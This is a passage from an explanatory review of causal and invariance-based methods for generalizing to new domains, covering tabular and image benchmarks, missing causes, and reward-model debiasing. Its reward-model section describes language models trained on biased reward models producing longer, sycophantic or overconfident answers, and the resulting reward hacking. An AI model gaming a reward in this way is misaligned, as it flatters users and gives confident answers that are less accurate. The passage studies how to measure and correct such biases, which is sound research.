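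Kaur and colleagues also repeated their test with both lighting and camera angle but swapped the attributes' types, telling the algorithm that angle was the causal attribute and lighting the independent one. Accuracy fell from 69.6% with the correct types to 65.1%. Ordinary training reached 64.0%, so the swap removed most of the method's advantage. The standard errors were between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so the remaining 1.1-point gain could be noise.

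They also simulated one dataset for each of three types of attribute. As the theory predicts, holding the label fixed worked better for the causal and selected attributes, and not holding it fixed worked better for the confounded one. The right constraint also gave a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. On the dataset with the causal attribute, their method reached 89.3% in the test environment. To check whether its advantage came only from having more information, they let the other methods treat each value of the attribute as a separate environment. The best of these reached 75.0%, so on this dataset the extra information did not help much without knowledge of how to use it.

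Comparisons between different methods are harder to interpret, because differences in implementation can matter as much as the choice of condition. On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached 66.0% accuracy in the worst group, and the method of Kaur and colleagues reached 84.5%. An existing conditional MMD method enforced the same condition with the same information but reached only 77.0%, less than the 78.5% of an adversarial method that enforced the wrong, marginal condition. The same caution applies to large benchmarks. Tan and colleagues, for example, compare nineteen algorithms but assume a single graph, in which a document's source influences both its text and its label.

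The toy experiments may also understate the harm a wrong penalty would do in practice. The researchers chose each method's settings using validation data from the test environment, so they could avoid the penalty strengths that caused a collapse. A developer with data only from the training environments can't do this. The accuracies in the table also all come from an environment where the spurious association had disappeared. In the worked example, the wrong penalty lowers accuracy by 13 points in such an environment, where Z matches the label half the time, but by 23 points in the training distribution.

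## Do models restricted to causal features predict better on real data?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers added the spurious association themselves, so they knew that removing it would help. They can't be sure of this with real datasets. If causal relationships are more stable than others, a model that uses only the causes of the label should lose less accuracy than an ordinary model when applied to a new hospital, state or school.

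### Sixteen tasks with tabular data

To test this, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data were tables with readable columns such as age and education, so the researchers could consult earlier studies on what causes what. They sorted the columns using fixed rules, shown here for the task of predicting whether someone has diabetes:

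| Group | Rule | Features in the diabetes task |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the label, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, former smoking, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal | Causal, or plausibly so, even if the label may also affect the feature | The four above, plus obesity, diet, exercise, current smoking, alcohol, mental health and others |
| Anti-causal | The label almost certainly affects the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, heart attack, stroke, health insurance |

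Diet is only arguably a cause of diabetes, since people often change what they eat after a diagnosis. Insurance is anti-causal because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to buy it.

The strict causal sets were often very small:

| Task | Environments | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | US region | 23 | 15 | 4 |
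| Unemployment | Level of education | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | US region | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | Type of insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Correct answers in an online course | School | 15 | 13 | 9 |

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt ran 12 training methods, or 23 if the data included at least two large training environments, and tried 50 settings of each. That came to 42,000 models. They chose the settings using validation data from the training environments, as a developer would have to, and then measured accuracy in an environment not used in training.

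Models with all the features had the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, both in and out of distribution, though in some cases the lead was within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features matched or beat those with only the strictly causal features in every task. In seven tasks, models restricted to causal features mostly predicted the more common label for everyone.

In seven tasks, models using all features lost significantly less accuracy when moved to a new setting than models using only causal features. A model that is less accurate overall can still have a smaller drop, but the causal features had one only in predicting death in hospital, where the model simply predicted the majority label. The accuracy of such a model falls whenever the majority label becomes less common, so it isn't reliably stable either.

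Five of the tasks had anti-causal features. In these tasks, a model using only those features did no better in distribution than always giving the same answer, and in two of the five it did extremely badly out of distribution. Surprisingly, adding the anti-causal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved out-of-distribution accuracy in all five.

A feature that doesn't improve accuracy on its own can improve it in combination with others, because accuracy changes only when a predicted probability crosses 50%. Suppose that 15% of people have diabetes and that high blood pressure triples the odds. Someone with high blood pressure has a 35% chance of diabetes, so the best guess is still "no". If the person's other features already put the chance at 30%, tripling the odds raises it to 56%, and the best guess becomes "yes".

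### Causal training methods and discovery algorithms

Nastl and Hardt also tried five training methods that look for a causal predictor without sorting features by hand, including IRM and risk extrapolation, on the eight tasks with enough training environments. None improved on ordinary methods that used the arguably causal features. The causal methods' accuracy usually fell between that of the strict causal set and the arguably causal set. They may have found roughly the same causal features as the researchers, or they may just have been weak predictors.

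Algorithms for learning causes from data rarely returned any. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in one of six tasks, and the PC algorithm, which tests for conditional independences, returned some in four of 14. A variant of PC that allows for hidden confounders did so in one of 14. PC classified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although the effect more plausibly runs the other way. The features these algorithms selected never predicted better than the arguably causal set.

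The researchers had probably put some features in the wrong group, so they trained another 460,000 models to see whether that mattered. They removed one feature at a time from the causal set, added one at a time to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features per task. In 15 of the 16 tasks, no model trained on a reduced or random set did significantly better out of distribution than the models trained on all the features.

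The exception was ASSISTments, the online course, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly on the first attempt. Some feature subsets did better in new schools, and all of them left out the skill the question tests, such as rounding. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so this result doesn't favour causal models. Nastl and Hardt don't explain the exception. Schools may differ in which skills they teach well, which would make the skill's effect on the answer vary between schools.

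Causal effects can differ from place to place. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but helped much less in California. They argue that social scientists, unlike many researchers in causal machine learning, see no general reason to expect a causal effect to be the same everywhere.

They also suggest why using all the features might work so well. Suppose that environments differ only in how common each combination of features is, and that every combination occurs in all of them. The best prediction for each combination is then the same in every environment, and a model with plenty of data can learn it. If a model uses only some of the features, the best prediction may change between environments, because people who share those features may differ in the ones left out.

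The study is consistent with the worst-case theorem for causal predictors, which assumes that the data include every direct cause of the label and that the features may shift by any amount. In simulations, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features did best only when the shift was strong. They conclude that ordinary tabular data seldom meet the theorem's assumptions, and that researchers who favour causal methods need to produce real datasets on which those methods predict best.

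### Ordinary training on image benchmarks

Image researchers had already found a similar result. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite for algorithms meant to work in new environments. One of its datasets, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. A model is trained on three of these styles and tested on the fourth. The first version of DomainBed compared nine algorithms, including IRM, on seven datasets, which required training 45,900 networks.

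Ordinary training matched or exceeded the state of the art, with average accuracy 0.8 to 2 points above the best published result on four datasets. Some of that lead may have come from using larger networks, since most earlier work on PACS had used a smaller network. But every algorithm in the suite had the same networks and data augmentation, and the specialized algorithms still had no clear advantage over ordinary training.

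Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed much of the earlier apparent progress to inconsistent experiments. Many researchers did not report how they chose their settings, so they may have used data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that an algorithm is incomplete unless it comes with a way to choose its settings without such data. This matters for the penalties in the previous section because some of them worked well only at the right strength.

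Six years later, IRM still trails ordinary training on PACS. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists an average of 81.1% for IRM and 83.8% for ordinary training. Nearly all algorithms score about 96% or more on photographs. Most of IRM's gap comes from sketches, where it scores 71.1% and ordinary training scores 77.1%. Some newer methods beat ordinary training. The best reached 87.3% by sending different inputs to different specialised parts of the network, not by enforcing a causal condition.

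The list also includes an MMD penalty, which scored 81.4%. This version makes the distribution of the model's features similar across environments, whatever the causal graph, so its low score is weak evidence of how a penalty chosen to fit a known graph would perform.

Tests outside DomainBed gave special methods little more support. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), even methods that excel on synthetic tasks still suffer large losses on WILDS, a collection of ten real-world datasets that includes satellite images and tissue slides. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that special methods clearly beat ordinary training only when the researchers planted an extreme spurious correlation and then reversed it. In that case ordinary training did worse than chance, but the special methods were still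 far less accurate than a model that ignored the planted feature.

The benefit of removing spurious features also depends on the amount of training data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) used a version of Colored MNIST in which the change in colour reduced accuracy much less than in the original. With 500 training images, out-of-distribution accuracy was 69% for ordinary training, 72% for IRM and 82% for a model that saw only grey images. With 2,000 images, the figures were 90%, 91% and 93%, so a causal method could improve little on ordinary training.

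### Do the benchmarks test the right thing?

These results might mean that spurious features rarely do much harm in practice, or that the benchmarks seldom contain the kind of change that causal methods guard against. PACS tests models on new kinds of image, such as sketches, but it has no background that goes with dogs in training and with horses at test. *OoD Bench* (2022) calls the kind of change in PACS "diversity shift" and distinguishes it from "correlation shift", in which an association between a feature and the label changes, as in Colored MNIST. *Spawrious* (2023) similarly argues that, apart from Colored MNIST, the DomainBed datasets have no explicit spurious correlations built in.

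Even a dataset in which the spurious association changes may be a poor test. If the association only weakens, as in the earlier example where it fell from 90% to 80%, a model that uses the spurious feature can still predict better than one that doesn't. Ordinary training would then rank first on the benchmark, and the results wouldn't show what happens when the association reverses.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, that most of the leading benchmarks can't measure the benefit of removing spurious features. These benchmarks strongly show a pattern known as "accuracy on the line", in which the models with the highest in-distribution accuracy also have the highest out-of-distribution accuracy. Researchers had often taken this pattern as a sign that spurious features are not a serious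 problem. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues work out the conditions under which a test can reliably reveal that a model depends on a spurious feature, and show that the pattern should not be strong under those conditions.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube scores well on test images from the same source but can miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

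In a follow-up study, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such failures inside the existing benchmarks. They trained hundreds or thousands of varied models on each dataset and recorded each model's in-distribution accuracy and which out-of-distribution examples it got right. An algorithm then searched for a group of those examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. To guard against coincidence, they checked each group on models not used in the search.

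| Dataset | What differs in the test environment | Size of the largest such group |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Hospital system | 55,000 of 71,433 |
| Online comments | Groups mentioned | 25,000 of 52,823 |
| Tumour slides | Hospital | 60,000 of 146,722 |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | Source of the photographs | 800 of 2,656 |
| Terra Incognita (wild animals) | Camera location | 1,500 of 6,122 |
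| PACS | Drawing style | 250 of 3,929 |

On the full set of chest X-rays, the correlation between in- and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86. On the selected group, about three-quarters of the images, it was −0.60. The overall correlation was still positive because models with higher in-distribution accuracy gained more on the other images than they lost on the selected group. In Terra Incognita, the selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots. The pictures left out, such as one of a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight, looked more like the training pictures. The correlation stayed positive in random groups of the same size and was close to zero among the examples misclassified most often, so the selected groups aren't just the hard cases.

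These groups show that an average can hide a systematic failure. They don't show that a causal method would have prevented it, since the study compares only ordinary models. Someone who cares only about average accuracy in the new hospital should still choose the model with the best in-distribution accuracy, but someone responsible for the patients in the selected group would choose differently.

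The direction of the correlation between in- and out-of-distribution accuracy is also an imperfect guide to whether a dataset has a spurious feature. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on Colored MNIST with different numbers of wrong labels. With few wrong labels, the two accuracies rose together despite the spurious colour, but with many, one rose as the other fell. On satellite images with wrong labels, the negative correlation disappeared if training stopped before the model had memorised the errors. Whether a benchmark with a spurious feature shows accuracy on the line therefore depends partly on how clean the labels are and how long the models train.

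Keeping only the benchmarks on which ordinary training fails also risks circularity, because researchers can then learn which methods work when a spurious association breaks, but not how often one breaks. Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks help address how often this happens, because their environments were ordinary divisions, such as regions and schools, which nobody chose in order to make ordinary training fail.

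Pre-training makes the image results even harder to interpret. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the environments in standard benchmarks are not well separated, and suggests that large models may have already seen similar images during pre-training. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends training from scratch or pre-training without labels, and using several test environments at once.

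### When a cause is missing

The tabular results may also be due to causes missing from the data. Four columns can't contain all the causes of diabetes, for example. Salaudeen and Koyejo prove that a model using only some of the causes may look stable across all the training environments and still fail in a new one if the missing causes change there.

Other features can partly make up for a missing cause. Zuo and Wang work through a small example in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*:

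Y = C<sub>1</sub> + C<sub>2</sub> + ε<sub>Y</sub>

X = C<sub>1</sub> − C<sub>2</sub> + ε<sub>X</sub>

The label Y has two causes, C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub>, but the dataset records only C<sub>2</sub>. It also records X, which has no effect on Y. For instance, C<sub>1</sub> could be a patient's health, and X a laboratory measurement that reflects it. C<sub>1</sub>, C<sub>2</sub> and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

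A causal model uses only C<sub>2</sub>, and its best prediction is C<sub>2</sub> itself. Its error is C<sub>1</sub> + ε<sub>Y</sub>, so the mean squared error is 1 + 1 = 2.

A model that also has X can add it to C<sub>2</sub>, which gives C<sub>1</sub> + ε<sub>X</sub>, a noisy reading of the missing cause. Half of this reading is noise, so the best estimate of C<sub>1</sub> is the reading divided by two. The prediction is therefore C<sub>2</sub> + (X + C<sub>2</sub>)/2, and its error is

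C<sub>1</sub>/2 − ε<sub>X</sub>/2 + ε<sub>Y</sub>.

The mean squared error is ¼ + ¼ + 1 = 1.5, a quarter less than without X.

Now suppose that the model moves to an environment where X has extra noise of variance w, perhaps because the laboratory has changed its equipment. The middle term grows from ¼ to (1 + w)/4, and the total error becomes 1.5 + w/4. This passes 2 when w is greater than 2, and from then on the causal model is better. Other changes have different effects:

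| Change in the new environment | Error using C<sub>2</sub> | Error using C<sub>2</sub> and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| C<sub>2</sub> varies more | 2 | 1.5 |
| The average of C<sub>1</sub> rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| X has extra noise of variance 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X has extra noise of variance 4 | 2 | 2.5 |

When the missing cause shifts, the causal model's error triples, while the predictions of the model with X adjust because X shifts too. This could explain why Nastl and Hardt's causal models often lost more accuracy than models with all the features, but nobody has shown that it does for those 16 tasks.

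X does harm only because the model keeps giving it the old weight. With extra noise of variance 4, a model refitted to the new environment would give the reading a weight of one sixth instead of one half, and its error would be 1.83, still less than 2. But refitting requires labels from the new environment.

Searching for stable relationships doesn't help if the average of C<sub>1</sub> varies among the training environments. The average of Y then varies between those environments even when C<sub>2</sub> and X are held fixed, so no set of features passes the invariance test. A method such as invariant causal prediction then predicts the overall average for everyone.

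### Choosing features for each environment

A developer often has plenty of unlabelled data from the new environment. In the example, extra noise in X would show up there as a larger variance and a weaker correlation with C<sub>2</sub>. Zuo and Wang use such clues to decide which features to trust:

1. Pool the training environments and fit one model for each candidate set of features.
2. Summarise the features in each environment, for example by their variances and correlations.
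3. Measure the error of every model in every training environment, and train a selector to predict from the summary which model will do best.
4. In a new environment, compute the summary from unlabelled data and use the model the selector picks, or a weighted average of several.

The method doesn't need a causal graph, but a user who knows some of the causes can require every set to include them.

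In simulations of the example with a mix of shifts, the average error was 3.38 for C<sub>2</sub> alone, 2.29 for both features and 2.11 for the adaptive method. The method can't learn when to drop X unless X becomes unreliable in some of the training environments. With no disturbances in training, its error was 2.42, the same as always keeping X. With only five very noisy observations per environment, its error was 3.96, compared with 3.34 for always keeping X.

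Zuo and Wang then used the bike-rental records on which Subbaswamy and colleagues had tested graph surgery. They treated each of 730 days as an environment and predicted rentals from four weather measurements. The mean squared error was 33.8 for the adaptive method and 35.1 for ordinary regression. Invariant causal prediction found no stable features in any run, and its error was 47.4. A more flexible model, which lets the weight of every feature vary with the day's weather summary, had the lowest error, 30.4.

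In a second test, they predicted incomes from US census records, treating each state as an environment. The adaptive method's error was 0.614 and ordinary regression's was 0.617, a difference much smaller than the variation between groups of states. The flexible model had about the same error as the adaptive method when it learned its own summary of each state. With a fixed summary, its error in Alaska, which looked unlike any training state, was 24.1, compared with 0.89 for the adaptive method and 0.78 for ordinary regression. The adaptive method chooses among fixed models, which limits how far off its predictions can be in an unfamiliar state.

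Some changes are impossible to tell apart from the features alone. In the worked example, adding noise of variance 4 to either C<sub>1</sub> or X raises the variance of X from 3 to 7 and leaves its covariance with C<sub>2</sub> the same. If the noise is in C<sub>1</sub>, the error is 6 without X and 2.5 with it, so the model should keep X, but if the noise is in X, the error is 2 without X and 2.5 with it, so the model should drop X. Only outside knowledge, such as a report that the laboratory has new equipment, can settle which change has happened. The method also needs a batch of cases from the new environment, so it can't be used for a single patient from an unknown hospital.

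### Real cases where causal knowledge helped

Nastl and Hardt point to two medical cases that seem to favour causal modelling. In one, a 1997 study by Cooper and colleagues used records from 78 US hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that low-risk patients could be identified and safely stay at home. Caruana and colleagues later pointed out that patients with asthma had a lower death rate than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model trained on these records could therefore rate asthma patients as low-risk, and they could be sent home without the treatment that had kept such patients alive.

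Restricting the model to causal features would not have fixed this. In the records, asthma affected survival by leading to intensive care, so it would have counted as a cause. The developers needed to predict what would happen under a different treatment, P(death | do(home care)), and a graph that includes treatment shows this. The case shows the value of asking the right causal question, but it doesn't measure how much more accurate a causal model would have been.

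In the other case, Nestor and colleagues measured performance by training models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and testing them on later years. In 2008 the hospital switched to a system that recorded many measurements differently, and models trained on the raw columns became much less accurate. Accuracy fell much less if experts had first grouped the columns into clinical concepts, so that different records of the same bodily quantity counted as one feature.

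Nastl and Hardt say that this supports causal modelling if the clinical concepts reflect causal relationships. A narrower explanation, which doesn't require that assumption, is that the new system changed how staff recorded a patient's condition, not the condition itself, and the grouping removed the part that had changed. The experts had to know what the columns meant, but not which ones caused the outcome.

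Salaudeen and Koyejo's method tries to isolate the causes automatically. It learns one set of features meant to be causal and another for everything else, and pushes the two to be independent given the label. On synthetic and real data, its average accuracy was about the same as that of other methods, but its accuracy in the worst environment was higher.

Worst-group accuracy also improved most in the earlier tests on sentence pairs with negation words and photographs of blond celebrities, where researchers had not deliberately added the association. But the researchers in those tests knew which attribute to suspect and had it labeled in every training example. Nastl and Hardt's tables did not provide this information.

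## How are these methods applied to language models and reward models?

A reward model is trained on human preferences to score answers. Developers use its scores to train a language model to write answers that score highly.

The preferences usually come in pairs: a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Training then fits the scores r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> so that

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>2</sub>)</sup>).

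Raters should therefore prefer the higher-scoring of two answers 73% of the time when the scores differ by one point. If raters more often pick answers that are long, neatly formatted or in agreement with the user, the reward model can lower its training error by rewarding those attributes, whether or not they made the answers better. The language model then produces more of them. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from training on human preferences.

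### The assumed graph

Causal work on reward models typically assumes two routes from an answer to a preference:

prompt and answer → substance → quality → preference

prompt and answer → surface attributes → preference

The substance of a response includes its accuracy and relevance, and its surface attributes include length and flattery. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, represent the raters' bias as a direct arrow from the surface attribute to the preference. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, assume that surface attributes provide no further information about quality, given the prompt and the substance.

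For length, this graph is often wrong. An answer with an extra worked example is longer because of the example, so the graph should have an arrow from substance to length. Suppose half of all answers include a useful example, and 80% of those are long, compared with 20% of the rest. A reward of 1 for the example and 0 otherwise averages 0.8 among long answers and 0.2 among short ones. A penalty that makes rewards independent of length would push the model away from this reward, even though length isn't used to compute it. Comparing only preferred answers with each other doesn't help, because the arrow from the example to length is still there. The model could reduce the penalty by rewarding the example less or by giving long answers lower rewards.

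Length can also affect quality itself, as when a longer, slower explanation is easier for a beginner to follow. In such cases, removing the influence of length also removes part of what raters rightly value.

Preference data may not show which of these is happening. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the output designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so a preference for length would look almost the same as a preference for quality. Raters picked the output designed to be better 66.9% of the time. *JudgmentBench* also had raters judge new versions with the lengths reversed, but rewriting an output to a new length may change its substance too.

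Some developers have overcorrected for reward models' preference for length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, comparing a wrong answer, a correct answer and a wordier version of the correct answer. The wordy versions averaged 477 words and the originals 171. When the correct answer was wordy, an older model chose it over the wrong one more often, but several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, chose it less often.

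### Penalising a surface attribute

Wang and colleagues apply the independence penalties described earlier to reward models. For length bias, they sort answers into bins by length, measure the maximum mean discrepancy between the rewards in every pair of bins, and add these discrepancies to the training loss. One version compares all answers, and the other makes the comparisons separately for preferred and rejected answers.

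They tested both penalties on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Each prompt contained a question and the user's tentative answer. They put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and at the start of the rejected answer in the other 20%. They used each reward model to train a language model, then sampled 50 answers per test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The overall penalty lowered this to 62.6%, and the penalty within preferred and rejected answers lowered it to 19.8%.

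The theory explains why the within-group penalty did better. The researchers added the phrase based on which answer was preferred, so in these data the label caused the attribute, and the penalty should hold the label fixed. Their own graph has the attribute causing the label. The user's tentative answer was also always correct, so the test measures only the use of a phrase and doesn't show whether the model would stop endorsing mistakes.

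Another task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative after training on data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as comedy. The within-group penalty left the least concept bias but lowered accuracy on reviews mentioning the concept. Averaged over three concepts, accuracy on these reviews was 73.9% with the ordinary reward model, 88.0% with the overall penalty and 57.6% with the within-group penalty. On restaurant reviews, the within-group penalty reduced the bias and raised accuracy above 97%.

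Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) later compared this kind of penalty with their own method, CausalRM, in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. The maths columns below show accuracy on ordinary preference pairs, with the penalty applied to length. For the dialogue columns, they applied the penalty to the opening "Sure, here is the response:", which they had added to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected answers in training, and to 30% of each at test time.

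| Reward model | Maths, training distribution | Maths, other datasets | Dialogue with planted opening, training source | Dialogue with planted opening, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| MMD penalty | 69.3% | 83.6% | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% | 61.2% |

Neither method lowered ordinary accuracy on maths. CausalRM raised ordinary accuracy on dialogue without the planted opening, from 70.6% to 72.3% on the training source. CausalRM's rewards varied less with length than those of the model with the length penalty.

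CausalRM doesn't require anyone to name the surface attribute. It splits the model's internal representation into two parts and computes the reward from only one, the "causal" part. An adversary tries to predict preferences from the other part, and training changes the representation to make those predictions fail. But this objective contains no information about which features are spurious. The planted opening predicts preferences in the training data, so the objective favors moving information about it into the causal part.

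It is unclear why the method still resists the planted opening. The method also limits how much information each part can carry. Removing both limits reduced accuracy on the planted-opening test from 70.6% to 46.0%, which is worse than guessing. Removing only the limit on the causal part made almost no difference on the training source.

### Training on edited answers

Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, changes the training data instead. A language model lists the attributes that should determine quality for a given question, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one attribute at a time, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

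These edits may change surface attributes too, since a clearer answer is often longer. To counter this, Crome pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so the reward model learns not to favour one for its length or style, and nobody has to list the surface attributes in advance.

The table compares Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds tied pairs. RewardBench is a standard test of whether reward models rank answers correctly, and reWordBench applies changes that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrases.

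| Reward model | RewardBench, average | Difficult chat | Safety | reWordBench, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 63.4% | 76.1% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 72.0% | 73.8% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 85.2% | 68.8% | 83.5% | 67.9% |

Crome had the highest average on both tests, but RRM did better on difficult chat. Rewording the answers lowered accuracy by 17.3 points for Crome, 17.9 for RRM and 20.6 for ordinary training. Because Crome and RRM dropped by similar amounts, most of Crome's lead over RRM on reworded answers reflects higher accuracy in general. These results used a fairly small open model as the editor. With a stronger editor, Crome's RewardBench average rose to 87.8%.

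Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealised model, such edits let training recover the true effects of the quality attributes. The proof assumes that quality attributes do not affect surface ones, but they acknowledge elsewhere that influence can run in both directions. Because a paraphrase may change the substance, they prefer to use unrelated questions as a source of ties.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, assume a different causal graph, in which the answer depends on both the intention behind the prompt and "artifacts" that are independent of the prompt, such as verbosity. They train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the answer, and use the reconstruction error to adjust the reward model's training. The error is small when the answer closely reflects the prompt, regardless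 of the answer's length.

This raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. On pairs containing a longer and a shorter version of the same answer, the reward model's score moved from 24.6% to 48.0%, where 50% means no preference for either length. It also lowered safety accuracy from 89.7% to 88.2%. A good refusal doesn't do what the prompt asks, so the decoder can treat it as off-topic. The researchers switch off the adjustment in extreme cases, which only partly solves the problem.

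### Measuring an effect with imperfect rewrites

Before removing a bias, a developer needs to know how large it is. Comparing the average rewards of long and short answers is misleading, because the two groups also differ in other ways. Asking a language model to change only an answer's length is better, but the model may also correct spelling or formatting.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. Suppose an answer's reward is g(attribute) + h(everything else), and the original has the attribute but is full of typos:

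| Version | Reward |
|---|---|
| Original | g(1) + h(typos) |
| Rewritten to remove the attribute | g(0) + h(clean) |
| Rewritten again to restore it | g(1) + h(clean) |

The top row minus the middle row is the attribute's effect plus the effect of the typos. The bottom row minus the middle row is the attribute's effect alone, g(1) − g(0). RATE averages this second difference over many answers.

One test of RATE measured how a reward model's score changes when a film review begins with a vowel, which should not matter. The researchers added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6, and both its first rewrite and the rewrite of that rewrite scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives zero. Across the dataset, RATE's estimate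 stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimates from single rewrites and simple averages became increasingly wrong.

The rewriter's unintended changes can vary between rewrites, as long as they have the same distribution in both directions and their effect on the reward adds to the attribute's effect without interacting with it. Rewrites that change length could easily violate the first condition. If the rewriter adds useful facts when lengthening an answer and drops them when shortening it, the estimate will include the value of those facts.

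For several leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than simple averages did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. The maths test by Fein and colleagues used one rewrite per answer, so unintended changes may have contributed to its results too. RATE only measures a reward model, so it doesn't affect the model's accuracy.

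### When one bias replaces another

A reward model can pass a test for length bias and still train a worse language model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) lowered the reward by a penalty proportional to the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words). The language model's answers became shorter, as intended. They also became more confident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Neither change occurred in training without the penalty. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage.

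Lamparth and colleagues explain this by noting that the answers used to test a reward model differ from those a language model writes after training on it. Length and confidence may both correlate with quality in the test answers. Once length is no longer rewarded, training can make the language model's answers more confident instead, producing combinations of features that were rare in the test. They prove that no score computed only on the test answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the true quality of every answer is known. In their survey of 30 published corrections, none reported enough evidence to rule out the harmful outcomes. The gains on RewardBench described above are therefore incomplete evidence that a method will improve the final language model.

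Yang and colleagues trained language models with their reward models. On maths problems from the training distribution, models trained with CausalRM gave correct final answers 74.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those trained with an ordinary reward model. This is more direct evidence of a benefit, but it doesn't show which spurious features the method removed.

### Correcting the language model itself

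Causal prompting leaves the reward model and the language model unchanged. The front-door method of Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, requires measuring only the prompt, the model's written reasoning and its answer, not the bias from pre-training. A separate encoder measures how similar chains of reasoning are. Its measurements may differ from the language model's, so the researchers train it to match more closely. They report good results on seven language-processing datasets, with open and closed models. These datasets test task accuracy, so the results don't show how the method would affect which answers people prefer.

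In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to ignore a user's race or gender when it is irrelevant. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in that attribute and labelled each pair by whether the answers should be the same, should differ, or could reasonably do either. Training penalizes different answers only for pairs that should get the same answer, so the model could still answer men and women differently about sex-specific cancer screening, for example.

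Comparing the rewards for the two prompts directly would be unreliable. A reward model learns only from comparisons within a prompt, so its scores for different prompts need not share a scale. The reward model in this study also tended to score identical answers higher when the prompt described a white or male person. The researchers therefore score both sets of answers under the same prompt, after swapping the demographic words. If x and x′ are the two prompts, y and y′ their answers and τ the swap, the quantity to minimise is

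½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])².

Ordinary training on the reward model made answers more helpful but increased the differences between groups. The new objective reached a similar reward on prompts that mentioned no demographics and scored best for consistency in open-ended answers. A simpler method made the model's next-word probabilities similar for both prompts. It did well on multiple-choice tests of bias but much worse on open-ended answers, where the model inserted short demographic phrases. All the methods slowed the growth of bias during training, but none kept the model as consistent as it had been at the start.

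## What can be done when the graph is only partly known?

Nobody has a verified causal graph for how raters form their preferences, or for most other prediction tasks. A modeller can usually rule out some graphs but is left with several. She can look for a method that works under all of them, calculate how badly a model could perform under them, or gather evidence to rule out more.

### Penalties that suit several graphs

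Suppose a model diagnoses a disease from scans, and the type of scanner is correlated with the diagnosis. The scanner is a causal attribute if staff send patients they have diagnosed to a portable machine, and a selected attribute if the dataset left out some combinations of scanner and diagnosis. If the core features cause the label, both graphs require independence given the label, so the modeller doesn't need to choose between them.

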